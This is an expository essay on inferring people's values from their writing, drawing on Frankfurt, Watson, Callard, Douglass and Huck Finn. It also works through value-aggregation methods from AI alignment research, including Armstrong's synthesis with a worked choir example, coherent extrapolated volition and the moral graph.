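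People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients. He doesn't want to take the drug, and might even make sure that he can't. Ruth, by contrast, wants her desire to read to be strong enough that she reads. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and argues that a person can have one only if she already has the first-order desire to some degree. Ruth finished a novel, which suggests that she already has some desire to read.

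Frankfurt also compares two addicts who both always give in to their craving. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered whether he wants his craving to move him. By siding with his desire to stop, the unwilling addict makes that desire "more truly his own". The philosopher Owen Flanagan was an unwilling addict himself. In *What is it like to be an addict*, he recalls sincerely telling himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, and then using "again and again".

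An observer who recorded only how often the two addicts took the drug could not tell which one wanted to stop. She would need to see his failed attempts or read what he wrote about them. People with different second-order preferences may behave alike for years, so writing is unusually good evidence of those preferences.

But Frankfurt was explaining what makes someone a person, not what makes something a value. He allows that people may form second-order volitions on a whim, without thinking seriously about what is at stake.

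### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a second-order desire is only another desire. Ruth may want to act on her desire to read, but on tired evenings she may also want to be someone who can relax without feeling guilty. She then has two competing second-order desires on top of two competing first-order ones. A third-order desire could favour one of the second-order desires, but we could ask why that third-order desire should have any special authority.

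Frankfurt had anticipated this and argued that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one desire. Watson replies that the commitment would then be what matters, not the higher-order desire, and Ruth could just as well commit herself directly to reading. Frankfurt later changed his emphasis and, as Scanlon describes, asked which of a person's higher-order attitudes she identifies with wholeheartedly.

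Watson starts from the difference between valuing something and desiring it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, but she doesn't think there is anything to be said for doing it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good and defensible life. On this account, Ruth wishes she wanted novels more because she already judges that they are worth her evenings.

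Watson also points out that a desire can temporarily change a person's judgement, so that something seems worthwhile only while she wants it. Ruth may have written her resolution an hour after finishing a novel she loved, or in disgust after a whole day on her phone. A reader who wants to know what she thinks when she is calm should check whether she makes the same judgement in entries from ordinary days.

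Watson's account also limits how far a person can fall short of an ideal and still count as holding it. If Ruth were never inclined to read, even when she had the time and a good book, this would count against the claim that she values reading. She read only one novel in three months, but that is enough to show that she is sometimes inclined to read.

### Lewis on desiring to desire

David Lewis, who imagined the interpreter of Karl, based his theory of value on second-order desires despite this objection. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) proposes that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions involve becoming fully acquainted with it in imagination.

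Under the theory, Ruth can value reading even if she rarely reads, because she wants to want it. She can also be wrong. If she vividly imagined a year of evenings with novels and no longer wanted to want them, her resolution would have been based on a poor idea of what reading is like.

The doctor is a problem for this definition of valuing, because he wants to want the drug, but it would be odd to say he values it. Requiring that a person want the desire for its own sake would exclude the doctor, who wants the craving only as a way to help his patients. But then Ruth's sentence alone doesn't establish that she values reading, because she may want to enjoy novels only to have something to say at her book club.

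Lewis denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he also admits that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying this.

### Callard on aspiration

Ruth may not be able to imagine a year of reading novels very well, because she has hardly read any. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often pursue things whose value they can see only in part. One of her examples is a student who takes a music course because she wants to appreciate classical music, which she doesn't yet enjoy much. If the student fully understood what was good about it, she would already value it and have less to learn.

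Callard thinks such a student acts on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic, an idea she introduced earlier in *Proleptic Reasons*. The student can understand part of her reason now, for example that a friend she admires loves this music, but she will understand the rest only if she becomes the person she is trying to become.

Callard also rejects the idea that people change their values by making one big decision. In a review of *Aspiration*, Thomason illustrates this with people who decide to become parents. They imagine parenthood and watch other people's children long before they decide, and the process can stop and start. In the same way, Ruth's resolution may be one moment in a change that began when a colleague lent her a book last summer. Her evenings in March don't show that the change has failed.

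*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, objects that Callard's aspirants have no desire for their pursuits, only intellectual respect for them. This is a useful warning when reading resolutions, because people can easily write respectfully about things they don't care about. But an aspirant can also feel desire. Ruth, for example, may have finished her one novel at two in the morning because she couldn't put it down.

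Later texts can help distinguish respect from aspiration. If Ruth is learning to value novels, her reasons for reading should become more specific. In January she might write that reading is good for the mind, and in October that a new translation has ruined her favourite narrator's jokes. If she only respects reading, she will probably still be writing something like "reading is good for the mind" the following January.

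For inferring values from writing, Watson's account seems the best guide to settled ideals, and Callard's to new ones. Frankfurt and Lewis describe the wish to have a certain desire. Many aspiring people have this wish, but the doctor in Frankfurt's example has a similar one without holding the ideal.

### Choosing for tonight and choosing for later

If people have ideals that temptation keeps them from following, they should choose differently when the temptation is further away. Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman (1999) tested this in *Mixing Virtue and Vice* by having people choose three films to watch on different days. The list included demanding films such as *Schindler's List* and light ones such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. Some people chose each film on the day they watched it, while others chose all three on the first day. About two thirds of people choosing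 for the same evening picked a light film, compared with well under half of those choosing for a later date.

This fits the idea that people mean to watch serious films and then give in to easier ones. But the researchers recognised that people also like variety when they choose several things at once, which could lead someone to include a serious film whether or not watching such films is one of their ideals. People may also choose a serious film for next week because they expect to be less tired then.

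Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman (2009) found a similar pattern among paying customers. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* analyses four months of records from an online company that rented DVDs by post. It distinguishes "should" films, such as documentaries, from "want" films, such as action films. Each customer tended to keep "should" films longer than "want" films. When customers rented two films one after the other, they returned them in the reverse order about 12% of the time, and slightly more often if the first was more of a "should" film than the second.

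The records show when customers rented and returned films, but not when or whether they watched them. A customer who kept a documentary for three weeks may have an ideal she isn't living up to, or she may be waiting for a free evening to watch it properly. The difference between the two kinds of film shrank as customers gained experience, perhaps because they got better at watching documentaries or at predicting which ones they would watch.

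In *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off*, Poruz Khambatta and colleagues (2023) asked people what they ideally wanted. They built systems that based personal recommendations on either these ideal preferences or people's actual ones, and tested them in an experiment with 6,488 people. People clicked somewhat less on recommendations that matched their ideals, but they felt better off, considered their time better spent, and were willing to pay more for the service.

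A company that counted only clicks would have concluded that people liked the ideal recommendations less. Edelman argues that we can trust people to know what is best for their own lives without treating their clicks as conclusive evidence of what they value. The experiment supports this, although people who have just read something meant to improve them may say their time was well spent because they think it should have been.

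### Paying to be held to one's word

Some people go further than stating an ideal and agree to forfeit money if they fail to follow it. This is an example of a commitment device, an arrangement people enter to restrict or penalise their own later choices. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested one with smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered a randomly chosen group an account in which they could deposit money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

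Of the smokers who received the offer, 11% signed up. The whole group, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a group that received no offer. If the offer affected only the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11). The difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months, when nobody still had money at stake.

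A smoker who was content to smoke would have had little reason to sign a contract that put his own money at risk if he didn't quit. Signing is therefore good evidence that a smoker who says he wants to quit means it. It doesn't measure how much he would sacrifice, because someone who feels sure of quitting expects to get the whole deposit back.

Refusing is much weaker evidence than accepting, as with the offer to cancel Martin's parking permit. Some of the 89% who refused may have been content to smoke, but others may have distrusted the bank, had no cash to spare, or sincerely wanted to quit but declined to bet on it because they knew they would probably fail.

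A man who signs a contract in June to stop smoking and then smokes in July has made two conflicting choices. So has a woman who votes to ban cages but buys eggs from caged hens. In both cases, what the person says may help an observer decide which choice better represents their values.

### Douglass and the Fourth of July

Nations also declare ideals that they don't live by. In 1776, the US Declaration of Independence stated that "all men are created equal". More than three million people were enslaved in the United States on 5 July 1852, when Frederick Douglass spoke at an event marking the Declaration's anniversary in Rochester, New York. Douglass had escaped from slavery 14 years earlier and become one of the country's leading abolitionists.

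Douglass began by praising the founders for risking their lives for a principle. Then he asked what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave, and answered that it showed the slave, more than any other day, the injustice of his condition. He called the celebration a sham. He said that Americans wept for the defeated revolution in Hungary, and that they denounced the foreign slave trade as piracy while tolerating the slave trade between their own states.

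In much of his speech "What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?", Frederick Douglass explains why he won't argue against slavery. He asks whether he must prove that a man is entitled to liberty, and replies, "You have already declared it." He also declines to prove that the slave is a man, because slaveholders concede this in their own laws. In Virginia, he says, a black man could be put to death for 72 crimes, of which only two carried the same punishment for a white man. The legislators must have believed that slaves could understand the law and choose whether to obey it. Southern states also made it a crime to teach slaves to read, but had no such laws about animals.

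Here Douglass infers what slaveholders believed from how they acted. The inference is strong because their conduct went against their own interest. They would have found it convenient to deny that slaves were responsible for their actions, but they needed to punish slaves, and doing so treated them as responsible.

In his 1852 speech on the Fourth of July, Frederick Douglass accused the nation of hypocrisy, but he also called the principles of the Declaration of Independence "saving principles" and urged his listeners to be true to them "at whatever cost". These positions are compatible, because a standard can be good even if the people who profess it are insincere.

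### What a declaration shows about its authors

Five years later, Chief Justice Roger Taney used the founders' conduct to reach the opposite conclusion about their words. In the Dred Scott case (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that black Americans could not be citizens. Taney argued that the founders could not have meant to include black Americans in the Declaration's "all men", because the founders' conduct would then have flagrantly contradicted their principles. Abraham Lincoln replied in a speech that year that the founders knew equality did not exist and had no power to create it at once. He said they meant to set a standard that a free society could keep approaching, even if it never fully reached it.

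Taney's argument assumes that such men would not declare a principle they were breaking, but people often do. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration, enslaved hundreds of people, yet wrote that he trembled for his country when he remembered that God is just. Taney's reading fits him poorly. Lincoln's is better, though it is generous to someone who freed so few of the people he enslaved.

The Declaration is weak evidence of what the other signers believed. They needed to justify a rebellion against the king, and equality was a useful premise whatever they thought about slavery. Congress removed a passage by Jefferson that condemned the slave trade, and he blamed this partly on South Carolina and Georgia. The final text contains what enough delegates would accept, so we can't infer from it how any one of them understood "all men".

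Douglass's argument doesn't depend on what the signers thought, because he was addressing people who endorsed the Declaration by celebrating it every year. He could ask them to live by it or stop celebrating. Some defenders of slavery instead rejected the principle that all men are created equal. Senator John C. Calhoun told the Senate in 1848 that it was false. This position was consistent, but it meant giving up the nation's most famous justification for its existence.

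A declared ideal can gain force after its writers die. People the writers ignored can quote it, and those who profess it then have to answer them, change their own conduct, or openly reject the ideal. In 1848, the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls adapted the Declaration of Independence to say that "all men and women are created equal", and Frederick Douglass was among those who signed.

### Borrowed, adaptive and oppressive ideals

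Ideals can also do harm, and people may have had little say in acquiring them. Ruth may have got hers from teachers who thought novels were superior to other pastimes. Someone with few options may lower her ideals to match them, and philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive. For example, a farmer's daughter in 1850 might write that she wants to be content with keeping house, when no college near her admits women. Some ideals help other people keep their power, as when a servant resolves to be more obedient to a master who beats him.

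A borrowed ideal can still be a person's own. Everyone gets their ideals from somewhere, and Douglass took his central principle from a document written by a slaveholder. Whether a person would keep an ideal after learning where it came from and seeing the alternatives seems more important than its origin. Watson similarly describes someone brought up to think divorce wicked who still recoils from it even though she sees no reason to stay married. He doesn't count her aversion among her values because she doesn't endorse it.

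What a person writes about the sacrifices an ideal requires may offer another clue. Watson contrasts two men who give up sex. One thinks celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, but recognises that he is losing something. The other thinks his desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss. The first has evidently weighed the alternative, while the second may never have allowed himself to. This is only a clue, because someone can be right to reject a desire completely, as the mother in Watson's example is.

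We can test whether an ideal is adaptive by giving the person more options. If a college opens nearby and the farmer's daughter applies, her wish to be content at home was probably an adjustment to having no choice. If she thinks carefully about going and decides to stay, her ideal looks more like her own, although her family may be pressuring her.

Thorough indoctrination defeats most of these tests. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson gives the example of the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from birth to like their place in it. They might want to have exactly the desires they do. Watson concedes that his own theory faces this problem too, because a well-conditioned citizen could calmly defend her way of life. To criticise her ideal, we would have to argue that it is bad for her or that she acquired it unfairly. Both arguments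 rest on normative assumptions that we can't infer from her writing.

Sometimes a person's ideals are worse than their desires. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a boy who has grown up among slaveholders travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He writes her a letter saying where Jim is, and feels washed clean of sin. Then he remembers Jim's kindness to him on the raft, decides that he will go to hell instead, and tears up the letter.

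The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed Huck in 1974 as someone whose sympathy overcomes a bad morality. On Watson's account, Huck's loyalty to Jim looks like a mere desire that overrides his values, since Huck can't defend it. Lewis's account may do better, because Huck changes his mind while vividly imagining the man he is about to betray, but it is incomplete because Huck still thinks he is doing wrong. Someone who read only Huck's letter would have learned very little about him beyond what his town had taught him to value.

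## Making one account out of conflicting values

Huck wanted to be good by his town's standards, and he also cared about Jim. A reader who knew both would still have to work out how the two values fit together. Most people's writing contains milder conflicts of the same kind.

Audrey conducts an amateur choir and writes its newsletter. In one issue she says that anyone who sings flat deserves to be told. In another she praises a tenor who died that winter, writing that "in thirty years he never hurt anyone's feelings". She seems to value both frankness and kindness, but sometimes she won't be able to act on both.

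### Four explanations of a conflict

Audrey's two statements may not conflict. She might be frank at rehearsals, when singers can still correct a mistake, and kind after concerts, when they can't. She may also have changed her mind between the two issues. If she holds both values now and they conflict, she may trade them off, giving up some of one for enough of the other. Or she may have no common measure for them, in which case philosophers call the values incommensurable.

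| Explanation | Evidence for it in her writing | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Different situations | She praises frankness when writing about rehearsals and kindness when writing about concerts | She describes an evening when she wanted to be both and couldn't |
| Change over time | Her early newsletters praise frankness and her later ones kindness | She praises both throughout |
| Trade-off | She corrects soloists but overlooks the same mistakes in the back row | Her choices don't depend on how much is at stake |
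| No common measure | She can't decide, and a small extra reason on one side doesn't help | She settles similar cases quickly |

A difference between earlier and later texts can look like a change in values when only the kind of writing has changed. If Audrey only began writing obituaries in 2015, her newsletters would become kinder that year even if she had not. It is safer to compare texts of the same kind from different years, or to look for a sentence where she reports the change herself, such as "I used to think singers wanted the truth".

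The last two explanations are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose Audrey can't choose between giving a solo to Derek, who badly wants it, and telling him he isn't good enough. If the options were equal to her, a small advantage to one of them, such as being spared a phone call, should settle the matter. If she learns of that advantage and is still as torn, the options weren't equal. But she may be torn because she doesn't know how Derek would take the news. If she writes "would he leave the choir?" in her diary, that suggests she lacks a fact and could decide if she had it.

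Whether honesty and kindness conflict for Audrey also depends on what she means by them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) shows that "honesty" can stand for several different values. One person means choosing words carefully so that nobody misunderstands, while another means speaking from the heart even when it is risky. Audrey has plenty of room to be kind while choosing her words carefully, but she may have less if honesty means speaking from the heart.

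### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't identify a person's values, has proposed a way to combine one person's conflicting preferences into a single score for each outcome. He wants an AI to be able to act on the result, but anyone who wants one account of Audrey's values could try the same steps.

The method starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences, the small mental comparisons that he counts as pieces of a person's preferences. An investigator would collect these by asking short hypothetical questions, to avoid creating new preferences, and weight each one by how strongly the person holds it. The investigator would then group similar preferences, extend each group to situations the person hasn't considered, put the groups on a common scale and add them up according to their weights.

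Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* gives an early numerical version. Each value has a weight from 0 to 100 and can endorse or reject other values on a scale from −1 to 1. Second-order preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, therefore raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

Suppose Derek sings flat at the final rehearsal and asks Audrey, in front of everyone, whether he was in tune. For now, assume she can only tell him the truth or reassure him. Telling the truth fully satisfies her preference for frankness (a score of 1) but not at all her preference for kindness (0), and reassurance does the reverse. If frankness has a weight of 60 and kindness 50, the truth scores 60 × 1 + 50 × 0 = 60 and reassurance scores 50, so on this account she would rather tell him the truth.

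Then we find a line in her diary, "I wish I were more generous to people who are trying." Say this wish has a weight of 30, endorses kindness at 0.5 and mildly rejects frankness at −0.1. A simple rule is to add the weight of the wish, multiplied by its endorsement, to each old weight:

kindness = 50 + 30 × 0.5 = 65

frankness = 60 + 30 × (−0.1) = 57

Reassurance now wins by 65 to 57, so one line in a diary has reversed the choice.

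These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Armstrong gives the example of someone who likes bacon but wants to be slim, and suggests noting that the person sometimes gives in, feels ashamed afterwards and takes precautions against giving in again. A reader of Audrey's papers could look for what she has given up for each value. If she once lost her best soprano by being frank and wrote that she would do it again, frankness deserves a high weight. But the reader couldn't tell from the diary whether that weight should be 60 or 70, and the answer to Derek depends on which it is.

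| Assumption | Frankness | Kindness | What she tells Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wish to be more generous | 60 | 50 | The truth |
| The wish, as above | 57 | 65 | That he was fine |
| Frankness starts at 70 | 67 | 65 | The truth |
| The wish endorses kindness at only 0.2 | 57 | 56 | The truth |
| The wish has a weight of 15 | 58.5 | 57.5 | The truth |

The last row is also what Armstrong's own formula gives for a wish with a weight of 30. To avoid circularity among values that refer to each other, he puts all the values in order, lets each one adjust only those after it, and averages the results over every possible order. Audrey's wish comes before kindness in half of the orders, so it has half the effect. This is enough to change what Audrey says, although Armstrong says there is "no real insight" in this part of the mathematics.

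The weights matter less if she has a third option. She could tell Derek that they will go through the solo together afterwards, and break the news in private. If this scores 0.7 for frankness and 0.6 for kindness, its total is 0.7 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 72 before we find the diary and 78.9 after. It beats both other answers in every row of the table. Armstrong expects that a compromise will often have the highest total when preferences are added together, because people's preferences are rarely completely opposed.

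The method also distinguishes rejecting a value from holding its opposite. "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight" are three different attitudes. The third should reduce the weight the method gives to slimness, but never below zero, because a person who stops caring about being slim doesn't thereby want to be fat. Similarly, if Audrey wrote that she was tired of worrying about singers' feelings, we shouldn't conclude that she wanted to hurt them.

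Some preferences are about one's own identity. Wanting to understand black holes oneself, for example, is different from wanting somebody to understand them. Armstrong thinks identity preferences are more fragile than others, and suggests combining them with something close to a minimum instead of a sum. Suppose Audrey wants to be a frank and kind person. One way of life would satisfy these wishes at 1 and 0.1, and another at 0.5 each. The first life has the higher sum, 1.1 to 1.0, but the second has the higher minimum, 0.5 to 0.1, because with a minimum great frankness can't make up for almost no kindness.

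Some preferences don't exist yet. Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. They would oppose it if they first heard that "lazy people can cheat" this way, and accept it if they first heard that "efficient people can optimise". He proposes averaging the views they would form in futures where nobody steers them, but concedes that defining those futures is a critical problem he still has to solve. It is also hard to see how anyone could introduce the person to liposuction without steering them, since any description requires a choice of words.

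### Objections to the synthesis

A reader commenting on *Resolving human values* complained that there are a million ways to formalise human values and that Armstrong had not explained his choices. Armstrong replied that not all of them had deep justifications. He was aiming for an adequate result, one that avoids disaster by the person's own standards and gives strong values a strong influence.

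Nobody can say how close an adequate result comes to the truth. In the online discussion of Armstrong's later research agenda, one commenter argued that people have preferences only relative to some model of them, so once an investigator has chosen a model and a procedure, no "actual preferences" remain to check the result against. The commenter found this liberating, because the task is then to model people as they want to be modelled. Another reply was that people do have preferences, but inconsistent ones, so the aim should be an approximation that covers the contradictions.

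Audrey could at least read the account and say whether she recognises herself in it. This check is useful but imperfect. Many people would reject any account of their values that a machine gave them, because they don't like being told what they want. Armstrong includes this among the problems he hasn't solved. He suggests that if people object to some accounts more than others, the difference is informative, even if the fact that they object is not.

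Critics also attacked the common scale. Armstrong proposed measuring each preference on a scale from the worst result the person could bring about to the best. But then two people who care about exactly the same things can get different results because one is able to do more. If Audrey came into money and could pay for singing lessons, the best she could do for kindness would rise. Reassuring Derek would then cover less of the scale and count for less, although she cared about him as much as before. Armstrong replied to a similar objection that the scale is supposed to reflect how much a person can do, and that he knew of no better one.

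Another critic worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong said that in such cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. This would help with Huck, who wished to be good and believed that meant handing Jim back. But to apply the rule, we, rather than Huck, have to judge that his wish is a bad one. Armstrong accepts a related limit, that an honest synthesis of a bigot's preferences will be bigoted.

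The method will also attribute values to someone who has none. One commenter imagined a man, John, who sleeps, picks flowers or kills cats at random. Armstrong answered that an AI would have to interpret John using assumptions that fit most people, and so would project human qualities onto him. Readers of a muddled diary may make the same mistake by carefully weighing two remarks that the diarist made for no particular reason.

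### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a procedure that doesn't use weights. A person compares general principles with her considered judgements about particular cases. When they conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until they agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

Audrey might start from the principle that singers should always hear the truth. Then she remembers Derek asking whether he had sung well at his wife's funeral. She is certain she was right to say yes, so she narrows the principle to telling people the truth when they can use it. But this implies that a doctor needn't tell a dying patient about an untreatable illness, and she thinks the doctor should. She might next try telling people the truth when they really want to know, and look for cases where this would be wrong.

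This process gives Audrey reasons she can state and apply to new cases, which a weighted sum does not. In remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong objects that equilibrium is too easy to reach, because very simple preferences are already consistent. Audrey could reach it just by deciding that feelings never matter. He prefers a messier synthesis that keeps as much as possible of what people want.

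Rawls has a good answer to the extreme case, since Audrey's certainty about the funeral counts against any principle that ignores feelings. The objection is stronger when she isn't certain, because she may drop an awkward judgement just to keep a neat principle. Two people with the same starting views could also reach different conclusions if they considered the cases in a different order.

Only Audrey can make these revisions, but a reader can sometimes follow them in her writing. If she wrote three drafts of a code of conduct for the choir, the changes between them would show which principles she dropped and which judgements she refused to give up.

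### What people would want if they knew more

Reflective equilibrium works with what a person currently believes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wish they were. He proposes this as the goal for an extremely powerful AI and introduces the idea with the example of a man choosing between two boxes.

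Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. His decision is for box A, but there is a clear sense in which he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his volition. To find someone's volition, we imagine what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had matured together with others.

The wish to be a better person is important in resolving these conflicts. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and would be horrified at himself if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

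Yudkowsky describes three ways a volition can be hard to read. Spread means it is unpredictable. Muddle means it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Suppose Audrey reassures Derek because she thinks the truth would drive him out of the choir, but he would much rather know. If she would tell him the truth once she learned this, her volition is to be frank, and the distance is short. A volition she would reach only after a thousand years of thought, such as no longer caring about music, is too distant to be useful.

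Yudkowsky recommends that, in ordinary life, someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree with. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". This seems a good rule for biographers too, although their subjects have often died and can't be asked whether they agree.

The "coherent" part of the proposal concerns humanity as a whole. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, limits the AI to goals that most people would predictably share after all this improvement. Critics have replied that there is no reason to expect people to agree, however much they learn. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 2004, saying that if humanity's volition is too chaotic to work out, the attempt must fail visibly and safely.

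Armstrong is wary of relying on such imagined people because their circumstances are so unusual, and the right circumstances can lead someone to endorse almost anything. He would use the preferences Audrey has in ordinary life and count her wish to be wiser as one meta-preference among them. His method stays closer to what she wrote but may keep more of her mistakes.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues asked people which values are wiser, instead of imagining a wiser person. They define a value as a set of things someone pays attention to when choosing, because attending to them is part of living well and not just a means to something else. Value B is wiser than value A in some context if a person who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A. This could be because B clarifies what mattered about A or balances A with other values. For example, someone who learns when to put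 honesty before tact may no longer need the rule "always be honest".

They tested the idea on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

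A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant about how to respond. If they gave a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what they had paid attention to in similar choices of their own, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It summarised the answers on a card, which the participant could edit. Of all participants, 97% ended up with a card.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. The result, called a moral graph, shows which values participants considered wiser than others.

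The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. They also showed each participant one value that others had judged wiser than the participant's own and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their own value's position was fair. The typical participant took 15 minutes.

The researchers used PageRank, a method first developed for ranking web pages, to find the best value for each context. If people judge value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, the first judgement also counts in C's favour. On the abortion question, women who had considered an abortion most often expressed the value "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

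The researchers explain the lack of open conflict in four ways. Some opposing slogans rested on values that don't oppose each other. Some values applied in different contexts. For other pairs of values, participants found a third that balanced the two. The researchers left the remaining conflicts, about 4%, out of the graph. This approach resembles the first steps we would take with Audrey, except that the graph combines many people's values and doesn't try to describe any one person.

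The stories are the weakest part of the design. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants who agreed may have been responding to a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the process. A further test could give other participants equally persuasive stories in which the person moves the opposite way. If majorities agreed with those too, the arrows would be weak evidence of which values are wiser.

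The paper also notes that the graph contained only one small cycle, in which each value counts as wiser than the last until one returns to the start. But a cycle had few chances to appear, because the graph's 100 arrows cover at most 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs among its 85 values.

Audrey's own writing may supply an arrow between two values. If she writes, "I used to tell people what was wrong. Now I ask them what they heard, and they usually know," she has described the second value replacing the first and explained why. Her account is better evidence than a stranger's judgment of an invented story, because she has lived by both values.

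### Values that don't form one ranking

Armstrong's method ends with a single scoring of everything a person might want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this misrepresents people, because their values can differ so much in kind that a person may find neither of two options better, yet not find them equally good. Their example is someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or move to one with material security and no political freedom. A single score can't leave two options unranked, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. The paper cites experiments suggesting that people do leave some options unranked, and concludes that such scores are at best approximations.

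They also object that a score leaves out reasons. Helpfulness and honesty are richer ideas than a ranking. To judge whether an act was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act served that aim. If we know only that Audrey preferred to reassure Derek, we can't tell what she would do if he were preparing for an audition. We could make a fair guess if we also knew that she reassured him because she thought he could do nothing with the truth that evening.

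Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest describing decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value. She then compares the values as far as she can in that context, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decides. This description keeps frankness and kindness separate until Audrey herself weighs them, and records where she couldn't weigh one against the other.

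One objection is that she still has to say something to Derek, and a person who can't rank her options may choose badly. Suppose someone leaves her democratic country for the secure one, and later moves back to the same town on a lower salary. If she can't rank freedom against security, neither move looks like a mistake, but she ends up worse off than when she started. Armstrong argues that as people gain more control over their own minds, the pressure to avoid such losses will push them towards a single, consistent way of scoring their options.

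The reply shows that people need some way to choose, but not that they need a complete ranking. The emigrant could avoid her loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up, without deciding how much freedom is worth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold more generally that rational agents needn't have preferences that fit a single score. But they concede that scores are useful because they are compact. A complete list of a person's comparisons would be impossibly long and would give little guidance in a new situation.

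It seems best for a reader of someone's papers to keep the values separate, along with the writer's reasons for them, and to combine them only when a particular decision requires it. Otherwise the reader can easily infer a ranking from a choice that didn't involve one. If Audrey tells Derek that he sang flat, she may value frankness above kindness, or she may have found no way to compare the two but had to answer because the choir was waiting.
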